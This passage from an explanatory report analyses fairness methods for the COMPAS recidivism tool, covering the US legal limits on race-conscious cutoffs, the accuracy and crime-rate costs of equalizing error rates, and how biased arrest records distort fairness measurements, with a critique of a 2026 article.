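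Cruz and Hardt also make it possible to relax the adjustment, which the original method did not allow. In one of their examples, allowing a gap of 5 points removed the need for random decisions. A court might reasonably prefer a small, known gap to deciding some cases at random.

### What each method asks of its user

| Method | Retraining | Race needed for each decision | Control over the trade-off | Repeatability |
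|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cutoffs | None | Yes | Direct limit on the gap | Same cutoffs each time, but some random decisions |
| Penalty on average scores | Once per setting | Optional | Weight found by trial | High for logistic regression |
| Reductions | Many times | No | Direct limit on the gap | Random choice among models |
| Altered inputs | Once | Yes | Little in the basic form | High once the conversion is fixed |
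| Averaging over race | None | No | None | High |
| Group offsets | None | Yes | None | High once the offsets are fixed |
| Adversarial training | Once per setting | No | Weight found by trial | Varies between runs |

An agency that buys COMPAS and can't see its formula can't retrain it. The agency could use separate cutoffs or group offsets, but both require each defendant's race. A developer who builds a new model has more options. If the model can't use race when it scores someone, the reductions method has a clear advantage over an adversary because the developer can set the permitted gap in advance. In Han and colleagues' benchmark, changing the adversary weight had no consistent effect. Adversarial training still makes sense when the developer needs a full ranking and wants to equalize error rates at every cutoff.

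### Race at the decision and race in training

Under separate cutoffs for Black and White defendants, a White defendant flagged at a score of 4 could point out that a Black defendant with the same score would not be flagged. American lawyers call this *disparate treatment*, and Zafar and colleagues observe that group cutoffs are unusable where the law forbids it. A model trained adversarially without race as an input always gives people with identical records identical scores, so a defendant could not make this comparison.

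The Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection binds state courts, parole boards and prisons. When a government classifies people by race, judges apply *strict scrutiny*, which requires the classification to serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored to it. The Supreme Court applies this test even when the aim is to help a disadvantaged group. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), which ended race-conscious admissions at two universities, the Court said that race may not count against an applicant. Outside university admissions, it named only two interests that its precedents had accepted as compelling: remedying specific, identified instances of unlawful discrimination, and preventing imminent danger in prisons, such as a race riot.

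Separate cutoffs would probably fail this test. Flagging more White defendants makes race count against them, and a general difference in error rates is not a specific, identified violation. A county might have a better case if it could show that its own police had unlawfully targeted Black residents and that this had inflated their scores. The Court has also been especially wary of using race to predict danger. In *Buck v. Davis* (2017), it ruled for a Texas prisoner facing execution whose own lawyer had presented testimony that being Black made him more likely to be violent. Separate cutoffs would usually favour Black defendants, but they would still make the prediction depend on race.

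The law on using race only in training is less settled. A rule that doesn't mention race is normally valid even if it affects racial groups differently, unless the government adopted it for a discriminatory purpose. Under *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a purpose is discriminatory if the government chose the rule because of its harm to a group, not merely in spite of it. A defender of adversarial training can say its purpose is to stop the score from revealing race. A challenger can reply that the training formula rewards the model for changing scores according to race, and that the developer knew more White defendants would be flagged as a result.

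Both sides can find support in cases about schools. In *Parents Involved* (2007), Justice Kennedy wrote that schools may pursue diversity through general measures, such as where they draw attendance zones, if they don't classify individual pupils by race. Adversarial training is similar in that the designer considers race but the finished rule doesn't use it. In 2023 a federal appeals court upheld a Virginia school's race-neutral admissions policy, although critics said the school board had adopted it to reduce the share of Asian American pupils. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024, with two justices dissenting. Neither case involved a model trained on people's recorded race, so it is still arguable whether that training is itself a racial classification.

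In the same article that defends error measures, Hellman argues that the law allows more use of race inside algorithms than many people assume. For example, a developer might use race to decide which other traits a model should rely on. Her argument supports adversarial training and the reductions method more than separate cutoffs, although the 2023 decision has made any deliberate use of race riskier.

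How a developer implements a method can matter more than its name. Bechavod and Ligett's penalty uses race only during training if the developer leaves race out of the model's inputs, but their COMPAS model included it, so a court could treat that model much like separate cutoffs. Methods that alter the inputs have the same problem because the conversion depends on each person's race. Averaging over race is easier to defend because changing a person's recorded race can't change the result.

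An agency could defend a separate cutoff for women more easily than one for Black defendants, because courts require an important government interest for classifications by sex and a compelling one for classifications by race. COMPAS already compares men and women with separate norm groups, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's objection to the tool's use of sex.

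## What equal error rates cost when the outcome is rearrest

Equal error rates usually require a trade-off, whichever method a developer uses. Researchers measure what is lost in different ways, but nearly all of them count arrests rather than offences.

### Kinds of cost

Separate cutoffs by race can lower accuracy without affecting the AUC, because the scores stay the same. Adversarial training changes the scores, so it can lower both. It also makes the scores less well calibrated when base rates differ, so an official would have to know a defendant's race to tell what risk a score represents.

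Neither accuracy nor the AUC directly measures the harm to people from needless detention or from crimes that detention would have prevented. In the earlier calculation from ProPublica's counts, randomly changing COMPAS flags until both groups have equal error rates adds 104 false alarms and 109 missed rearrests, or 213 errors in total. Accuracy gives every error the same weight, whether a false alarm means months in jail or an extra meeting with a caseworker.

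Corbett-Davies and colleagues let the two kinds of error have different weights. Write *d* = 1 if a court detains someone, and Y = 1 if that person would commit a violent crime if released. The value of a detention policy is then

*u* = E[Y*d*] − *c* E[*d*],

where E is the average over all defendants. The first term is the share of defendants whose violent crime the policy prevents, and the second is the share it detains, multiplied by a price *c*. If *c* is 0.2, detaining five people is worthwhile only if it prevents more than one violent crime. The best policy therefore detains everyone whose risk is above *c*.

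Accuracy turns out to be a special case of this formula. The share of correct forecasts is

1 − E[Y] + 2(E[Y*d*] − ½E[*d*]),

so maximising accuracy is the same as maximising *u* with *c* = ½. The losses of 2 to 5 percentage points in the adversarial experiments of Grari and colleagues therefore measure harm only for someone who thinks that detaining two people is exactly as bad as one rearrest. A court that cares more about liberty, or more about crime, would need a different calculation.

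### An estimate for Broward County

Corbett-Davies and colleagues made such a calculation for violent crime. Their own model predicted violent rearrest slightly better than COMPAS did, with an AUC of 0.75 compared with 0.73. They used it to compare a single risk threshold for everyone with three fairness rules. For each rule they found the thresholds that would prevent the most violent crime while detaining 30% of defendants. The results are averages over 100 random splits of the data:

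| Fairness rule | Detainees whom a single threshold would release | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

Both columns describe the same exchange. Because the number of detainees is fixed, the court releases a higher-risk person for each lower-risk person it detains. With equal false positive rates, it would detain more White defendants and release more Black defendants than under a single threshold.

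If a court detains 300 of 1,000 defendants, equalizing false positive rates would jail 42 people whom a single threshold would release, and free 42 others. If one in ten of the 700 defendants released under the single threshold would commit a violent crime, a 7% increase would mean about five more such crimes.

In theory, equalized odds would cause at least as large a loss as equal false positive rates alone, because it also requires equal false negative rates. An adversarial model could not avoid that loss if the risk estimates were already the best possible.

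The estimates rest on several simplifications, some of which Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out. They assume that all violent crimes are equally harmful and that all detentions are too, although jailing a child's only carer does more harm than jailing someone without dependants. They also count only immediate effects. If time in jail makes people more likely to offend later, the comparison misses that harm because all four policies detain the same number of people. The sample includes only people who could be observed outside custody for two years or until a violent arrest, so the results may not apply to defendants whom judges kept in jail.

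A court can also avoid part of this trade-off. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest collecting more data to improve the predictions, raising the threshold for everyone, or replacing jail with community supervision so that each false alarm does less harm.

The calculation also assumes that judges follow the thresholds. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) reviews evidence that many judges ignore risk tools' recommendations and may depart from them more often for Black defendants. A study of Virginia courts, which Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite in an article discussed below, found that judges gave Black defendants sentences 12% to 24% longer than those of White defendants with the same risk score. Equalizing a tool's errors would not remove that difference.

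### When arrests miss offences

Arrest records misclassify people in two ways. Someone who reoffends without being caught counts as not reoffending, so a correct flag is recorded as a false positive. Someone whom police arrest without cause counts as reoffending, so a correct decision not to flag them is recorded as a false negative. If either mistake is more common for one race, error rates can be equal when measured against rearrest but unequal when measured against actual offending.

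Suppose a county has 1,000 Black and 1,000 White defendants, and 500 in each group offend again. Police arrest 80% of the Black offenders but only 60% of the White offenders, and nobody else. A developer has trained a score until its recorded error rates are equal:

| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Offended and arrested | 400, of whom 280 flagged | 300, of whom 210 flagged |
| Offended but not arrested | 100, of whom 70 flagged | 200, of whom 140 flagged |
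| Did not offend | 500, of whom 140 flagged | 500, of whom 105 flagged |
| Recorded FNR | 30% | 30% |
| Recorded FPR | 35% | 35% |
| FPR among people who did not offend | 28% | 21% |

The score satisfies equalized odds on the arrest records, but a Black defendant who did not offend is a third more likely to be flagged than a White defendant who did not. The White group contains more uncaught offenders, and flags on them count as false positives. To bring the recorded false positive rate down to 35%, the developer had to flag fewer White defendants who did not offend. If police instead caught White offenders more often than Black offenders, the two columns would swap, and White defendants would have the higher rate of wrongful flags.

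An adversary given rearrest as the outcome would enforce this misleading equality. One trained for demographic parity does not use arrest records. If both races offend at the same rate, demographic parity is compatible with equal error rates on offending and may be the better target. But the predictor still learns from arrests whom to flag.

### How much the COMPAS gap could change

Nobody knows how many offences the Broward County records miss, but researchers can calculate the effect of different assumptions. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, assumed that the records include every Black reoffender but miss some White ones, and that nobody was arrested without having offended. They call these assumptions implausible but use them to simplify the mathematics. If the share of White defendants who reoffended without being caught,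 α, were 0.12, the White and Black reoffending rates would be equal.

In ProPublica's counts that means about 294 uncaught White reoffenders. The true error rates depend on how many of them COMPAS flagged. The middle column below assumes that it flagged them as often as White defendants who were rearrested, and the range covers every possibility from none flagged to all flagged:

| | White, as recorded | White, with 294 uncaught reoffenders | Possible range | Black, as recorded |
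|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR | 23.5% | 16% | 5% to 29% | 44.8% |
| FNR | 47.7% | 48% | 37% to 60% | 28.0% |
| PPV | 59% | 77% | 59% to 94% | 63% |

Both error-rate gaps remain even at the ends of these ranges, although these assumptions have the two groups reoffending equally often. Northpointe had attributed the gap to different rates of rearrest. In the middle column, a flag is also much more likely to be correct for a White defendant than for a Black defendant, which would undermine Northpointe's main defence.

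Fogliato and colleagues also show that the FPR gap is smaller than it appears only if COMPAS flagged fewer than 23.5% of the uncaught White reoffenders, the share it flagged among White defendants with no new arrest. The FNR gap is smaller only if COMPAS flagged more than 52.3% of them, the share it flagged among White defendants who were rearrested. These two conditions can't both hold, and anywhere between those figures both gaps are larger than those calculated from the records. The calculation is hypothetical and does not show that police missed 294 more White reoffenders.

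Arrest bias affects the inputs as well as the outcome. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023), compare two people who have the same number of past arrests but live in differently policed neighbourhoods. The person in the more heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer offences, because police there catch a larger share of them, but is still more likely to be arrested again. Adding neighbourhood to a model can therefore improve its predictions of arrest while making its predictions of offending worse. In their simulations, the model without neighbourhood predicts offending better in some settings but not all.

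That result matters for adversarial debiasing, which reduces a model's reliance on inputs that reveal race. If such an input predicts arrest mainly because it reflects policing, relying on it less could make the model worse at predicting rearrest but better at predicting offending. If the input also predicts offending, the model gets worse at predicting both. Measuring accuracy on rearrest alone doesn't show which has happened.

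Comparing people with similar arrest records does not avoid the problem, because two arrests imply 20 offences if police catch one in ten, and 40 if they catch one in twenty. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) found only modest bias in risk tools when it matched people in Harris County, Texas, on their arrest histories. To account for differences in arrest rates, the study used national surveys of crime victims and drug use to estimate the rate for each crime and group, then divided recorded arrests by those rates. This gives a better comparison if the national rates hold in Harris County, which is uncertain.

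### Bias varies by offence

The case that arrests are racially biased is strongest for drug offences. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova cite surveys in which White people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, although Black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. Police largely choose where to look for drugs, but they usually learn of a robbery from a victim or witness.

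For violent crime, the evidence points partly the other way. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, studied about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each involved one offender and one victim, both recorded as Black or White. Police arrested White offenders more often for every type of crime:

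| Offence | White offenders arrested | Black offenders arrested |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

Much of the difference comes from where people live. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest and 89% of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, 54% led to an arrest and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. Arrest rates may be lower where more offenders are Black because police put less effort into cases with Black victims, or because residents who distrust the police are less willing to help them.

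These figures cover only crimes that police knew about, and some of the arrests may have been of innocent people, so they do not show that police treat Black suspects leniently. When Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues adjusted for the circumstances of each crime, the size and direction of the link between race and arrest depended on which incidents they included. Florida was not among the 16 states. Gaps within a single police area are usually smaller than gaps across a state, so the figures in the table probably overstate any difference within one county.

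Still, they make it unsafe to assume that rearrest always exaggerates Black offending. ProPublica's main outcome includes drug offences and other minor crimes, so it is probably biased against Black defendants. Corbett-Davies and colleagues use violent arrests to estimate the effects of equal error rates. They defend this choice by noting that the racial mix of people arrested for violence resembles the mix in victims' reports. That makes violent arrest a more trustworthy outcome than general rearrest, but not free of error. Arrest rates also differ so much between offences that any tool trained on violent arrests will understate the risk of rape far more than the risk of murder.

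### COMPAS as a benchmark

Bao and colleagues argue that these problems make the COMPAS data a poor test of fairness methods in general. Besides the outcome, they object to the race labels, which officials record inconsistently and which treat "Hispanic" as a race, and to inputs such as prior arrests, which reflect past policing. They quote Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans, who recalled that three past arrests revealed little about a Black man there but suggested that a White man was "really bad news".

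The time frame also doesn't match, because a two-year follow-up includes arrests after the case has closed. A model can predict two-year rearrest well and still be poor at predicting what a defendant will do before trial.

Bao and colleagues blame the habit of comparing every new method on whatever data earlier papers used. Reviewers expect the comparison, so researchers repeat even flawed experiments. Bao and colleagues report that some researchers treat a high-risk rating as the desirable outcome simply because it is coded as "positive" in the file. They advise researchers not to use COMPAS as a generic example, and to work with criminal justice specialists or use well-designed simulations instead.

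The advice has had a mixed reception. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the field's datasets, agrees that a model's true fairness and accuracy may differ considerably from what the COMPAS records show. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts the criticisms but still uses COMPAS, purely for technical comparison with earlier work. That is reasonable if readers treat the results only as a technical comparison. An adversarial experiment on these records can show whether the training method closes a gap in recorded error rates, but not whether defendants would be treated more fairly.

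### Is the lost accuracy a real cost?

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that if arrests are a biased measure of offending, a model that predicts them less accurately may have lost nothing of value. They support this argument with new analyses of the COMPAS data.

They first estimate the effect of race on the COMPAS score. Their data contain 60,789 ratings, with separate ones for recidivism, violence and failure to appear in court. They compare Black defendants with everyone else by giving more weight to underrepresented kinds of people, by matching similar people, and by using a causal forest, which combines many decision trees to compare people with similar characteristics. They conclude that being Black raises the score by 12% to 19%.

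This is probably not an effect of race itself. The paper claims to control for criminal history, but the variables it lists include no measure of it. COMPAS relies heavily on criminal history, so differences in prior arrests could account for much of the estimate. The list does include the recommended supervision level, which probably depends on the COMPAS score and so should not be used to explain it.

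Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's second claim is that ordinary models amplify the bias in their data. Other defendants were 48% as likely as Black defendants to have a high rating in the file, and only 38% as likely in the predictions of a logistic regression trained on it. These figures compare high-risk ratings, as a footnote shows, but Cofone and Khern-am-nuai describe them as ratios of favourable outcomes and compare them with a common rule of thumb that such ratios should be at least 80%. If 40% of Black defendants and 19% of others had high ratings, 60% and 81% would have favourable outcomes, a ratio of 74%, which is much closer to 80%.

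The regression learned to predict the COMPAS rating, not rearrest, so the result shows that an imitation of COMPAS can be more skewed than COMPAS, not that COMPAS amplified the bias in arrest records. Some exaggeration is normal when a model turns probabilities into yes-or-no predictions. If 60% of people with the same characteristics have high ratings, a model with a 50% cutoff will predict a high rating for all of them.

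Imposing demographic parity with the grid-search version of the reductions method lowered agreement with the COMPAS rating from 76.0% to 52.5% for Black defendants and from 81.9% to 78.2% for others. These are drops of 23.5 and 3.7 percentage points, which the article reports as losses of 30.9% and 4.5% of the starting accuracy.

To find out what this meant for rearrest, they tested the models on 1,244 people, using a version of ProPublica's file without the error that Barenstein found. The article reports that "false negatives" for Black defendants fell from 63 to 2 and "false positives" rose from 107 to 250, but it defines these terms inconsistently. An early section defines "positive" as high risk. Under that definition, 58% of the Black defendants and 71% of the others in the test would have been rearrested, which contradicts every other analysis of the file. If "positive" means low risk,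 as in the article's conclusion, the rates are 42% and 29%, close to Barenstein's corrected figures. The results are therefore:

| | Black, ordinary model | Black, parity model | Others, ordinary model | Others, parity model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrested, flagged | 155 | 12 | 55 | 8 |
| Rearrested, not flagged | 107 | 250 | 124 | 171 |
| Not rearrested, flagged | 63 | 2 | 27 | 1 |
| Not rearrested, not flagged | 296 | 357 | 417 | 443 |

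The parity model reached near-equal error rates by flagging only 14 of 621 Black defendants and 9 of 623 others. In each group, it missed 95% of the people who were rearrested. Flagging nobody would also produce equal error rates and would be nearly as accurate. The model satisfied demographic parity in an extreme way, so its loss of accuracy is weak evidence of how much accuracy must be lost to achieve parity.

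Bias in arrests does not turn the loss into a gain either. If police catch Black offenders more often than White offenders for the same conduct, the Black defendants who were rearrested still offended, but the records are missing White offenders. A model that corrected for this would flag more White defendants, but the parity model cut flags on non-Black defendants from 82 to 9.

Wrongful arrests would support the argument more strongly. The parity model removed flags from 143 Black defendants who were rearrested and 61 who were not. Its accuracy in predicting actual offending among Black defendants would be no worse only if at least 41 of the 143 (29%) had been arrested without having offended, assuming the other records are right. The article has no estimate of how common such arrests are. According to the article, a fairness constraint might overcorrect, and it avoids reducing safety only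 if the correction is no larger than the bias in arrests. The article does not show that the parity model meets this condition.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai make a stronger argument when they say that courts care mainly about violent crime. Many of the 250 rearrested Black defendants whom the model missed may have been arrested for something minor, and leaving them unflagged might do little harm. Suppose a flag means detention and detention prevents the rearrest. Replacing the ordinary model with the parity model is then worthwhile, by the formula that Corbett-Davies and colleagues use, if *c* is above about 0.69. Someone who thinks a spell in jail is worse than a typical shoplifting offence could accept such a value. But this is an argument for detaining fewer people of every race, and it would apply equally to a model with no fairness constraint and a higher cutoff. The article does not test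 its models on violent rearrest, where Corbett-Davies and colleagues did find harm from fairness constraints.

The article also reports a model constrained to satisfy equalized odds and describes the results as equivalent, but they are much milder. Accuracy on rearrest fell from 74.6% to 74.2% for Black defendants and from 78.5% to 77.5% for others. The model did not equalize the error rates on rearrest, so these small losses do not show that fairness requires little loss of accuracy. The FPR gap narrowed from 17 points to 5, but the FNR gap only fell from 26 points to 21. The constraint probably applied to COMPAS ratings, and equal errors in predicting those do not guarantee equal errors in predicting arrests. The model also flagged about half as many people, 219 instead of 431, which accounts for part of the narrower FPR gap.

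The article also makes an argument that does not depend on arrests being biased. Research on *model multiplicity* finds that many models usually predict an outcome about equally well, so a developer can often choose one with smaller gaps and lose little accuracy. This fits the smaller losses in some adversarial experiments. It does not contradict the estimated trade-offs for Broward County, which compare each fairness rule with the best use of a single set of risk estimates. Choosing a different model can narrow the gap without losing accuracy only until the remaining gap reflects information that every accurate model needs.

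Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also suggest leaving some data out of risk prediction, such as drug arrests, because they are so racially skewed. This would address the bias in the data itself instead of relying on a constraint to offset it by the right amount. However, a narrower outcome leaves fewer cases to learn from. Violent rearrest is closer to what courts want to know about, but it is much rarer than rearrest in general, so a model trained to predict it would have larger random errors in a dataset as small as Broward County's.
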